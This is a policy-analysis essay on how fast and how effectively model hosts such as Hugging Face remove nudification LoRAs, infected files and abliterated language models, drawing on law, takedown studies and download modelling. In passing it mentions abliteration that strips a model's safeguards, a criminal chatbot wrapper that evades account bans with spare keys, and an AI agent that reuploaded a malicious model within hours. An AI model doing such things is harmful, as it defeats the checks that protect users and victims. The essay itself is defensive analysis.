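A shared list can work even if some hosts don't join. CivArchive almost certainly wouldn't, but if Hugging Face checked its files against Civitai's removals and took down the matches, many of CivArchive's links would stop working.

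### How often removed websites came back

Older kinds of online abuse give some idea of how much removals achieve when offenders can return. Moore and Clayton found that phishers broke back into about 22% of compromised machines within 24 weeks. Over the same period, 41% of sites that had hosted child sexual abuse images hosted them again. The two rates aren't fully comparable because the second includes free web space, where an offender can simply upload the images again.

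In most of these cases, somebody removed the page without fixing what had let it appear. Owners of hacked servers didn't fix the security hole, and free web hosts didn't check whether an apparently different customer was uploading identical content. A model host makes the same mistakes when it deletes a file but leaves the account open and doesn't save the file's hash.

Offenders can also move elsewhere. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, studied two crackdowns on the domain names that spammers advertise. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied police action against "booters", which are websites that sell DDoS attacks. These attacks flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working.

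| Action | What returned or moved | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| China's domain registry demands paper documents, December 2009 | Spammers switched from .cn to Russia's .ru | None |
| The registrar eNom suspends pharmacy domains, from September 2010 | 12% of the domains moved to another registrar and 16% stayed active | Probably small, as eNom had 9% of such domains |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 52% returned, half of them within 19 hours | Attacks fell by 20–40% for about six weeks |
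| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | All returned, half of them within 42 hours | No clear change |

The Chinese rules failed to reduce spam because they were strict in only one place. The lowest price of a .cn domain rose from one yuan to 69 yuan (about $10) around the time the new rules arrived, and spammers almost immediately stopped buying .cn domains. They used up their stock over the next six weeks while registering .ru domains, which were still cheap. Uploading a model is free on most hosts, so switching hosts after a ban is even cheaper.

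eNom did more damage to the people it targeted. It suspended 67% of the 1,223 pharmacy domains that Liu and colleagues had identified there, and owners could not move a suspended domain to another registrar. Most of those who did move acted before eNom reached them. One pharmacy network transferred 100 domains in three days. This is another reason for a host to act on a whole group of accounts at once, as it gives the rest no time to copy their files elsewhere.

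### Casual users and committed ones

The booter seizures affected sellers and the number of attacks very differently. Sites that returned after December 2022 got 80–90% fewer visits than before, even though most had kept nearly the same name. About three quarters of the IP addresses used to visit the seized sites were used to visit only one of them, which suggests that many customers didn't know where else to go. A popular booter directory had also closed, and search engines were listing fewer booters.

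Yet the attacks recovered within about six weeks. Two large booters, which together claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures, and small new ones replaced those that were seized. The police may not have caused all of the temporary drop, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Attacks also recovered within weeks after an earlier operation in December 2018, which Ben Collier and colleagues studied in 2019, and a large surviving booter took over much of the market.

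Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed sellers. This would explain why all 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back, as nine of them had already returned once. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* reports that several administrators arrested in a later operation had run sites that the authorities had seized before. Police were still seizing booter domains by the dozen in April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reports.

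One measure aimed at customers had a longer-lasting effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Model hosts could show a similar warning, at almost no cost, to anyone who searches for "undress" or "nudify".

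*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that it would be a success if booters stopped being easy tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals. That is a sensible standard for nudification models too. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may search Hugging Face and give up if he finds nothing. He is less likely to join a Discord group, learn about an archive and look up a file called "Test model", so a removal can deter him even if every file survives elsewhere.

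The standard works less well for abliterated language models, because a single committed attacker can do a lot of damage with such a model and loses little when a host deletes it.

Removals also last longer when fewer people want to keep the model. Hundreds of volunteers worked to save Civitai's celebrity models, but almost nobody except the maker has a reason to save a LoRA of a woman who isn't famous. If the host deletes it early, saves its hash and closes the account, the public copy may well be gone permanently. The maker can still keep a private copy or train another LoRA, and it is up to the police to stop that.

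## What makes a host act: law, money and publicity

A host's staff can delete a model within minutes of deciding to, so a long delay after a report often means they had little reason to hurry. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) found that Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai were mostly writing their own rules for these decisions. Since then, governments have passed laws, payment companies have made demands, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

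### Hosts in a legal gap

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than posts or videos, partly because a model contains content that nobody can see by looking at the file. The open language model GPT-J, for example, memorised at least 1% of its training data. They reason that if users can easily get illegal material out of a model, the law should treat the model like a compressed file containing that material, and a host that ignores a notice about it may be liable.

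The same model can produce hate speech or help researchers detect it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that he had trained on over 130 million posts from a message board known for far-right hate. His bot had posted there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo. Staff later blocked all access to the model.

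Neither platform law nor AI law clearly defined Hugging Face's obligations. Gorwa and Veale saw the company as a potential "chokepoint" because so many people get their models there. They wanted hosts to put more resources into careful and proportionate moderation.

Hugging Face had about 300,000 model repositories in August 2023 and has nearly eleven times as many now. It also has a content policy. The law covers more than it did then, but most of the new rules apply to images or finished services, not to files of model weights.

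### What a removal costs the host

The 6,500 or so models tagged as abliterated or uncensored can't be staying online because of what it would cost to review them. Nvidia is paying $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, about 86 times its revenue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. If a moderator costs $30 an hour and needs ten minutes per model, reviewing them all would cost about $32,500, or 0.02% of a year's revenue. Hard cases would take longer, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

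Hugging Face earns money from paid computing and services for businesses, so it loses almost no revenue directly when it deletes a free LoRA. But it can lose goodwill. People upload to Hugging Face because everybody else does, and some of them object to removals on principle. After the GPT-4chan decision, one user complained that "a model is a tool".

The host doesn't gain much from a removal either. The woman in a deepfake is rarely one of its customers, and a paying customer, such as a company that rents servers from Hugging Face, may never hear about her. Doing nothing is easy when the host has so little at stake either way, and that probably explains most of the delay better than greed does.

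Civitai has more to lose from banning a popular kind of model, because it sells credits for generating images on its site and would lose sales as well as visitors. It is by far the most prominent host for models that specialise in sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's own count of 446,000 LoRAs trained by users through the site in 2024.

### What the law requires

These are the main rules in December 2026. None of them gives a deadline in hours for removing a model.

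| Law | Who must act | Trigger | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Companies that store users' content | A well-explained notice of illegal content | Promptly, with no fixed deadline | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU ban on nudifiers | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Offering a system made for fake nudes or without adequate safeguards, or using one to make them | From 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher |
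| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms for user-generated content | A valid request from the person pictured | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation (2025 figure) |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content | Learning that content is illegal | "Swiftly" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

The EU's Digital Services Act covers Hugging Face and Civitai because both store files for users in Europe. A host must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. If a notice gives the item's exact address and makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal study, the law treats the host as knowing about the item. The host can then lose its protection from liability unless it acts "expeditiously". The host must also tell the person who sent the notice what it decided and give the uploader its reasons. Hugging Face's public discussion threads don't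 fit these requirements well, because the company's instructions don't promise a decision to the person reporting a model.

National regulators can certify expert organisations, such as child-protection hotlines, as trusted flaggers. Platforms must deal with notices from these flaggers first, though again without a fixed deadline. Trusted flaggers may report models, but platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover are exempt from this part of the law.

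The strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, so the platform is probably below the threshold, although the legal count can include visitors without accounts.

In the Netherlands, a victim can also complain to the consumer and competition regulator, ACM, about the platform itself if the platform ignores a request to remove images or responds too late.

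The Digital Services Act doesn't define which models are illegal. This became a problem after Grok's image editor, released in late December 2025, led to a flood of sexualised fakes of women and girls on the social network X (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* reports that more than 50 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission whether the act already banned nudity apps. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the later negotiations, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law".

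The European Parliament approved the EU's ban on nudifiers on 16 June 2026 as part of a package of changes to the AI Act. The final regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, but the ban has applied only since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The AI Act ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if this is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

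A Space called "Undress" clearly meets the first condition. The second condition could cover many ordinary image editors, since most of the leading ones failed AI Forensics' undressing test. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain its purpose, list possible safeguards, including filters on prompts and outputs and a way to report misuse. The provider must also correct reported misuse, but the recitals give no deadline.

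Under the AI Act, the provider of a Space is normally its developer, not Hugging Face. Hugging Face can still be obliged to act under the Digital Services Act once it receives an adequate notice, because a Space that breaks the AI Act is illegal content. This is an inference from how the two laws fit together, and there has not yet been time to test it in court.

The ban applies less clearly to LoRAs. It covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. Someone who uploads only a LoRA of an actress can therefore argue that it falls outside the ban. The developer of the base model can argue that adding a LoRA is a "significant technical modification", though adding one takes about a minute with common software. Courts will probably have to settle both points.

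The AI Act also exempts people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under criminal law instead, and a separate directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to make sharing such fakes a crime.

*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) raised doubts about enforcement before the ban started. Nine of the ten leading nudifier sites were still online on the ban's first afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, under Estonian law, appeared to be down. The Green politician Lena Schilling compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge the law, but the operators had known the start date since the summer and apparently were not worried about it.

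The ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, just over six million of them from the EU. Even if every site blocked EU visitors, about five sixths of the traffic would remain. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudifiers from spreading, presumably because of their app stores and advertising.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing intimate images. When the person pictured sends a valid request, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act, which covers AI-generated fakes as well as real photographs.

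The two-day removal rule does not cover the model that made the images. If a LoRA's page shows sample nudes of a woman, she can have them removed in two days, but the LoRA itself, which can generate unlimited more, may stay up. A removal request is still worth sending, because a moderator who has to open the page will see what the LoRA is for.

American hosts run little legal risk whether they keep a LoRA or delete it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects a service from being treated as the publisher of what its users provide, and it separately protects removals made in good faith. The main exceptions are federal crimes and intellectual property, which is why copyright complaints have their own procedure. The protection is weaker for a Space, because a court might decide that Hugging Face helped create an image that its own computers generated.

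Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it, including sexual fakes shared without consent. In February 2026 the government announced a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images. Digital Watch reports that a flagged image should disappear from all platforms, with automatic matching to stop new uploads, and that internet providers would get guidance on blocking sites that refuse to comply.

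These measures also concern images. The government has gone further to protect children. Its Crime and Policing Bill includes an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Unlike the other rules, this offence targets the model itself. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Britain planned a wider ban on nudification tools by the end of the year.

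Australia's regulator acted against a company in Britain that ran three of the world's most widely used nudify services, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*.

### What payment companies made Civitai do

Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned cartoons of incest in April 2025, a month before it banned models of real people, although a deepfake of a real woman has a victim and a cartoon need not. Payment companies worry about their own reputation and legal exposure, and their priorities don't necessarily follow the amount of harm.

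In May, Civitai announced that its card processor was ending its service despite the April concession, so customers could no longer pay by card. Within days the company banned all models of real people and told users that it had to do so to continue talks with specialist payment firms. It then deleted at least 50,000 models, by 404 Media's count. Journalists and researchers had criticised these models for two years without getting such a ban.

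Payment pressure explains such a sudden and broad ban much better than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. Losing card payments hurt Civitai's business immediately, whereas the act gave platforms another year to comply and didn't require them to delete models. The timing alone doesn't prove that money was the cause, because Trump signed the act in the same week and Civitai also mentioned new laws. A company with angry users also has a reason to blame somebody else.

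Pressure from card companies would probably affect Hugging Face less. Its larger customers don't pay for pornography, and a card company has no obvious reason to threaten it over a few thousand free files. The closest equivalent would be complaints from some of the more than 200,000 companies that use the platform. A bank that rents servers there might well object to the site offering a tool that makes fake nude images of politicians, but no such complaint is on public record.

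### Removals that followed publicity

The GPT-4chan case shows fairly directly that attention made Hugging Face act. Researchers criticised the model in public, and Hugging Face staff used the model's page to discuss what to do before they blocked it. Such a record is rare, and outsiders usually see only that an article appeared and that some models later disappeared.

It is harder to tell why Hugging Face removed the "offensive cyber" version of GLM-5.3, and it did not explain the removal to Stokel-Walker. The removal came a few weeks after Anthropic published its warning about GLM-5.3 and about a month after Nvidia announced the purchase. Either event might have made Hugging Face more careful, or a user might have reported the model.

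To measure the effect of publicity, a researcher needs to know how many models would have disappeared anyway. Suppose a journalist lists 100 deepfake models and 40 are gone a week later. The article probably led to about 38 removals if 2% of similar models disappear in an ordinary week, but only about 10 if 30% do.

Transformer's 2026 follow-up found that Hugging Face had removed some of the reported tools but left many similar ones up. This allows a rough comparison of reported and unreported tools, but it doesn't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of telling the host which models to remove. Journalists usually send a host their links before publishing, as AI Forensics did with its findings, so the host might have deleted the models after a private e-mail with the same list. A researcher could test this by reporting all the models to the host privately and then publishing a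 random half. For deepfake models, the published report should describe the tools without naming them.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, but it does not own the company yet. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). It still needs approval from regulators, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing. Any change in moderation since September is therefore Hugging Face's own decision, though its managers may already be taking Nvidia into account.

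Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer and says Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026). Nvidia could easily pay for more moderators and for the computing needed to run behaviour tests. But Huang has not said how many people will review reports or how quickly.

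A rich owner can also raise the maximum fine. For Hugging Face alone, 7% of revenue is around $10 million, so the higher limit of €35 million, about a quarter of its annual revenue, would apply to any fine under the nudifier ban. But EU courts often count a parent company's revenue when setting the limit. Nvidia's revenue was over $130 billion in the year to January 2025 and has grown since, so 7% would be more than $9 billion. No regulator would impose anything close to that for a slow takedown, but Nvidia's lawyers will want to know about the risk.

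Nvidia, however, has a commercial interest in keeping open models available. It sells the chips that people use to run them, it publishes more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and Huang recently co-wrote an open letter in favour of open weights. Nvidia now warns investors in its filing that governments might restrict open-source models. I expect it to act faster on infected files and deepfakes, which embarrass it and earn it nothing, and to be much more reluctant to restrict abliterated models.

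GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is a useful precedent. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange e-mail servers, which criminals were already breaking into. Security researchers suspected that Microsoft was protecting its product. GitHub said it was protecting users who had not yet installed the fix, and a few months later it rewrote its policy to explicitly allow most security research. Both explanations fit the facts. An owner with products of its own will face this suspicion whenever it removes something inconvenient, so Nvidia would do well to publish the reason for each removal.

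### The case against stricter duties

A host that faces a fine for keeping an item and no penalty for deleting it will delete too much. The earlier rule for disabling a reported model applies here with the host's own costs in place of society's. Suppose a mistaken removal costs a platform $20 in lost goodwill, while ignoring a valid request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act costs $53,088. The platform saves money by complying whenever the chance that a request is valid exceeds

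20 / (20 + 53,088) ≈ 0.04%

or about 1 in 2,650. If regulators punish only one ignored request in a thousand, the expected fine falls to $53 and the threshold rises to 27%. The certainty of punishment therefore matters as much as the size of the fine, for good and bad removals alike.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes this worse because it gives uploaders no procedure for contesting a removal request. That is perhaps tolerable for nude photographs, since a mistaken removal rarely does much damage, but it would be riskier for models, because deleting one can break the software of everybody who relies on it. Under the Digital Services Act, hosts must give reasons for removals, and most platforms must hear appeals and suspend people who repeatedly send baseless notices. A law on models should copy those protections.

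Civitai, a small host, blocked visitors from Britain in July 2025, saying it could not afford to comply with the Online Safety Act. A company the size of Nvidia can hire a compliance department, so strict rules may drive out small hosts and leave users with one or two giant ones and a few archives that ignore the law. The nudifier ban partly addresses this by capping a small company's fine at the lower of the two limits, so one with €1 million in turnover risks at most €70,000. Some of the necessary work also costs little, such as checking uploads against a list of hashes. Exemptions for small hosts will not help with archives that publish no takedown procedure.

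Researchers need deepfake models to study detection and models without safeguards to test safeguards, and they worry that hosts will stop accepting anything that looks dangerous. The EU regulation partly addresses this. Its recitals say that providers may still develop systems technically able to make such images, and they protect authorised testing for child abuse material. They also say that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, including as open source. A host may still find it easier to delete a researcher's model than to check whether the recitals cover it. Letting researchers download restricted models would help, provided that somebody checks who they are.

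The most basic objection is that determined people will get the models anyway. Kamachee and colleagues accept that no defence is perfect, but argue that even small obstacles reduce harm, and that hosts foreseeably increase harm when they don't look for models built for abuse. A legal duty, like removal itself, would deter casual users of nudification models far more than skilled attackers, so it may do little against hacking models.

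## How fast removal must be to reduce harm

Removing every malicious model within 48 hours might prevent nearly all of the downloads or hardly any, depending on how soon people download the models. Nobody has published such timings for malicious models. Phishing is again the best place to start, because two studies recorded when attackers reach their victims.

### When victims arrive

Many phishing pages load their logos and scripts from the website of the company they imitate, so a visitor's browser sends that company a request that often shows which page it came from. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, used these requests to follow attacks on the customers of a large financial company for a year from October 2018. They recorded 4.8 million customer visits across 404,628 phishing addresses.

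On average, 21 hours passed between a phishing attack's first victim and its last. The security industry detected the attack almost nine hours after the first victim, when 63% of the victims had already visited the phishing site. Browser warnings took about seven more hours to reach their full effect. Customer reports were no quicker, with the first arriving on average 9.62 hours after the phishing e-mails started.

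In a typical attack, even an instant response to detection would have protected little more than a third of the victims. Protecting the others would have required earlier detection.

But typical attacks account for little of the total damage. When Oest and colleagues grouped the addresses by domain, the largest 10% of attacks had 89.13% of the victims. One of these drew 49,627 visits in one day, so removing it the next day would have prevented none of those visits. The largest, hosted on a hijacked website, drew 145,306 visits over 259 days. If those visits came at a steady rate, cleaning up the site after a month would still have prevented almost 90% of them.

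The study covers only one company. It also misses attackers who copy the logo to their own server and never send victims back to the real site. The method could detect about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated the company.

*Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (Moore, Clayton and Stern, 2009) compared the lifetimes of phishing sites that appeared in one week of September 2008 with records of the spam advertising them. Attackers sent 53% of the spam for ordinary sites on the first day of a campaign, and 85% of the spam for fast-flux sites, which hide behind a changing pool of hijacked machines. But among sites still up after a week, attackers later sent fresh spam for 75% of the fast-flux ones and 35% of the ordinary ones. Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the paper, published under the same title, gives 75% for phishing sites in general, which is too high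 for ordinary ones.

The spam records also showed that defenders had been underestimating how long sites stayed up, because they counted only from the first report. Measured that way, ordinary sites lasted 52 hours on average. If each site was already up when its first spam arrived, the average was 134 hours, more than three days longer.

Spam is only a rough guide to victims, because people also open old e-mails. But the two studies explain why a host needs to remove new items quickly and keep trying to remove old ones. Most people who see a typical phishing page see it on the first day, but attackers keep sending visitors to pages that stay online. The older estimate of eight more victims for each extra day online is therefore plausible, at least for sites that attackers still advertise.

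### How many downloads a removal prevents

People find models through search, links and trending lists, not usually through a burst of spam, so downloads may be more spread out than visits to a phishing page. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model's daily downloads halve every h days and that the host removes it after T days. Then

share of downloads prevented = 2^(−T/h) × (1 − s)

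where s is the share of blocked users who find a copy somewhere else. After one half-life, half of the downloads are still to come, and after two half-lives a quarter are. The table shows the result when nobody finds a copy, so s is 0.

| Downloads halve every | Removed after 2 hours | After 48 hours | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 89% | 6% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
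| 7 days | 99% | 82% | 50% | 5% |
| 30 days | Over 99% | 95% | 85% | 50% |

A 48-hour removal deadline, like the one American law sets for nonconsensual intimate images, would be nearly useless for a model whose downloads halve every 12 hours, because it would prevent only 6% of them. It would be sufficient for a model whose downloads halve every month, where it would prevent 95%. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would raise these shares to 25% and 98%.

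If half of the blocked users find a copy, all of these figures halve. The 95% becomes about 48%, and even immediate removal could not raise it above 50%. For a model in steady demand, a host may therefore gain more from finding copies than from responding a day sooner.

### What download counters show

Measuring h is difficult. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) explain in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* that Hugging Face shows only a model's total downloads, with no history, so in September 2024 they began saving the totals every day. Lambert and Brand (2026) did the same for about 1,500 well-known language models in *The ATOM Report*. The table gives four of their examples, and the last column is calculated from their counts.

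| Model | First 7 days | First 30 days | First 90 days | Share of the 90-day total that came after day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 10.3 million | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million | 99% |
| GLM-5 | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 93,000 | 246,000 | 372,000 | 75% |

None of these models had a download half-life of only a few days. GPT-OSS 120B had slightly more downloads in its second three months than in its first three, so it has no half-life. Downloads of MiniMax M2.1 fell at a rate roughly consistent with a half-life of two to three weeks. For nine of the ten models with 90-day figures in Lambert and Brand, removal after a week would have prevented more than 90% of downloads in that period.

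Downloads of malicious fine-tunes probably fade sooner than those of the models in the table. Those models come from well-known AI companies, and their download counts include automated requests, such as a company fetching the same files every night for a test. Few companies are likely to build an automated test around a stranger's nudification tool. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that outdated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. To limit this effect, they counted at most one download per user per day and, for some results, excluded models more than a year old.

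*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that engagement with a model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. That figure comes from *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), which found that activity on a model's discussion page lasted 43.49 days on average. Because the figure measures comments, it doesn't give a half-life for a model's use. Only 8.5% of the models had any discussion activity, and people who download a model to make fake nudes have good reason not to discuss it in public.

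Choksi and colleagues also found that groups of users, including users of models tagged "not for all audiences", tend to move together from one new release to the next. If users of abliterated models do the same, then when a host takes two months to remove a model, most of its users will often have already switched to a newer one.

The five infected models of November 2026 provide a little direct evidence. Faisal noted that their download counter was still rising three to six days after upload. If demand had a half-life of 12 hours, downloads would have almost stopped by then, so demand seems to have lasted for at least several days, even if some of the late downloaders were researchers.

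A host can't safely wait to see whether a particular model loses popularity, because later downloads are hard to predict from early ones. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand put its total at 24.8 million in May 2026, more than a year after its release. The prediction was about 50 times too high, even though R1 was one of the most closely watched models in the world.

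### Services that come back

The earlier calculation for a wrapper that keeps losing its supplier works for any service that comes back after a removal. If each version lasts L hours and the operator then needs R hours to relaunch it, then

availability = L / (L + R)

If the operator takes four hours to relaunch a service, cutting its lifetime from 20 hours to two reduces its availability from 83% to 33%. If the operator can relaunch in half an hour, a lifetime of two hours still leaves the service available 80% of the time. To keep a service offline more than half of the time, the company has to remove it faster than the operator can bring it back.

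The few known relaunch times vary widely. The AI agent in ThreatRoundup's report was back on Hugging Face with a new malicious model in about five hours. Half of the booters (attack-for-hire websites) that returned after the December 2022 seizures were back within 19 hours. Phishers can relaunch with effectively no delay. When Oest and colleagues reported sophisticated phishing pages by hand, the attackers had already moved to new addresses by the time the old ones reached the blocklists.

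Some attackers also run many copies at once, like the game-cheat campaign with its 3,501 Spaces in the report by The Hacker News. If n copies go up and down independently, each with availability A, the chance that at least one is up is

1 − (1 − A)^n

If ten copies are each available a third of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is available at a given moment is about 98%. If the host removes all ten together, and relaunching them takes the operator as long as relaunching one, availability falls back to 33%. A moderator who finds one Space from a campaign like this should therefore look for the others before deleting it, if that takes minutes rather than days.

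Measuring a takedown by whether the service is back online can also understate its effect, because some customers never find the new address. The booters that returned after December 2022 were online again for most of the following weeks but had lost 80–90% of their visits.

### Three worked cases

#### An infected file on the trending list

The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter topped the trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer considered that number inflated. If 1% were real, or 2,440 people, and interest was halving every 12 hours, removal after 18 hours would have prevented 35% of the real downloads it would eventually have had, and removal after six hours would have prevented 71%. Removing it 12 hours earlier would have spared about 1,300 people.

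The real benefit of earlier removal was probably greater. A repository gets more visitors as it climbs the list, so most of the real downloads probably came near the end of the 18 hours. The actual removal may also have prevented much more than 35%, because the repository was at the top of the list when it disappeared. Few people look for another copy of a trojan, so s is close to 0.

#### A deepfake model in steady demand

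Deepfake models in the Oxford count had about 430 downloads each. A hypothetical LoRA of an actress would eventually reach that number, with daily downloads halving every 30 days.

| Removed after | Downloads prevented if nobody finds a copy | If a tenth of blocked users find one | If half find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 411 | 370 | 205 |
| 7 days | 366 | 329 | 183 |
| 30 days | 215 | 194 | 108 |

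If half of the blocked users can find a copy, acting after two days instead of seven prevents only 22 more downloads. Cutting that share to a tenth prevents 146 more, even if removal still takes seven days. A host that finds such a LoRA should remove it at once, then look for copies and check the rest of the uploader's account.

A LoRA of a woman who isn't famous might be downloaded only 20 times, and a single download by a classmate may cause most of the harm. Removal helps her mainly if the host acts before that classmate finds the model, so the percentage of downloads prevented is of little use.

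#### A wrapper with spare keys

A seller might run a criminal chatbot on a commercial model and keep spare accounts, so that replacing a banned one takes half an hour. If the AI company bans each account after two hours, the chatbot is available 80% of the time. If the company instead saves the chatbot's hidden prompt and blocks any account within a minute of sending it, availability falls to about 3% until the seller rewrites the prompt.

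If finding new wording that works takes four hours and the company again needs two hours to notice, availability is 33%. A company that bans accounts without saving the prompt will probably do much worse, no matter how quickly its staff work.

### When one download is enough

Download counts measure harm accurately only if every download is equally harmful. That is a reasonable assumption for an infected file, because each download puts one more computer at risk. But a single skilled attacker can use a capable hacking model against many victims for as long as he keeps the file.

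Suppose an abliterated model would eventually get 10,000 downloads, and each download has a one in a thousand chance of going to a serious attacker. If n people download it before the host removes it, the chance that at least one serious attacker has it is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Downloads before removal | Share of downloads prevented | Chance that a serious attacker has the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
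| 1,000 | 90% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 99% |

Measured by downloads prevented, removing a model after 100 downloads is only slightly better than removing it after 1,000, but a serious attacker is much less likely to have the model. Counting downloads can therefore understate the value of very early removal. It can also overstate the value of late removal, because preventing half of the downloads still leaves a 99% chance that a serious attacker has the model.

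The table applies only if one attacker can do most of the possible damage. If ten attackers would each harm different victims, reducing their number to five still prevents much of the harm, and download counts are again a fair guide to it. This is also true of nudification models, whose users mostly target women they know or admire. An attacker who can abliterate the original model doesn't need the upload, so even immediate removal may not reduce the risk as much as the table suggests.

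Early downloaders also have longer to misuse a model, so late removal prevents a smaller share of use than of downloads. If downloads halve every 30 days, removal after 90 days prevents 12.5% of them. If everyone who downloads the model keeps using it at the same rate, removal then prevents only about 9% of the first year's use. In practice, many people lose interest or switch to a newer model, but someone obsessed with the particular woman a model depicts is likely to keep using it because there is no newer model of her.

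### Acting before a decision to remove

A host can limit downloads without first proving that a model is malicious. Quarantine does this after a report, but other measures work earlier.

A host could hold each new upload for a day before the public can download it. If its checks catch a share q of malicious models during that day, the hold prevents a share q of all downloads of malicious models, whatever the half-life, because nobody yet has a copy to pass on. But this depends on the host's checks, and outside researchers found most of the malicious models known from 2026. Researchers couldn't download models during the hold, so the host would have to give trusted security firms early access. It would also have to check later changes, such as the trigger that Mir2k added to its models days after uploading them.

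Holding every upload would make thousands of honest people a day wait for their models to appear. A host could reduce this number by holding only uploads from new accounts, uploads that include their own code, and uploads that use a famous company's name without coming from its account. Attackers with stolen accounts would still get around part of this rule.

Keeping unreviewed models off the trending list is much less of a burden. The uploader loses some publicity for a few hours, but anyone with a link can still download the model. If 50 new models a day came close to trending, one moderator could review them all in about eight hours, at ten minutes each. This restriction would probably have prevented most of the real downloads of the fake Privacy Filter. It would do nothing about nudification tools, because people find those by searching for them.

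Popularity alone is poor evidence of safety, because attackers can fake it. In the game-cheat campaign, some of the GitHub accounts gave each other's repositories roughly 340,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, according to CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026). A host can check a model more thoroughly once it reaches, say, 200 downloads, so that an uploader who inflates the count triggers the check sooner.

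Such a threshold would also save work. Hugging Face reports that about half of the models it hosts have fewer than 200 downloads in total, and Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of all downloads. Checking the fastest-growing models first makes sense for infected files but not for deepfakes, since a LoRA of somebody's classmate may never reach 200 downloads.

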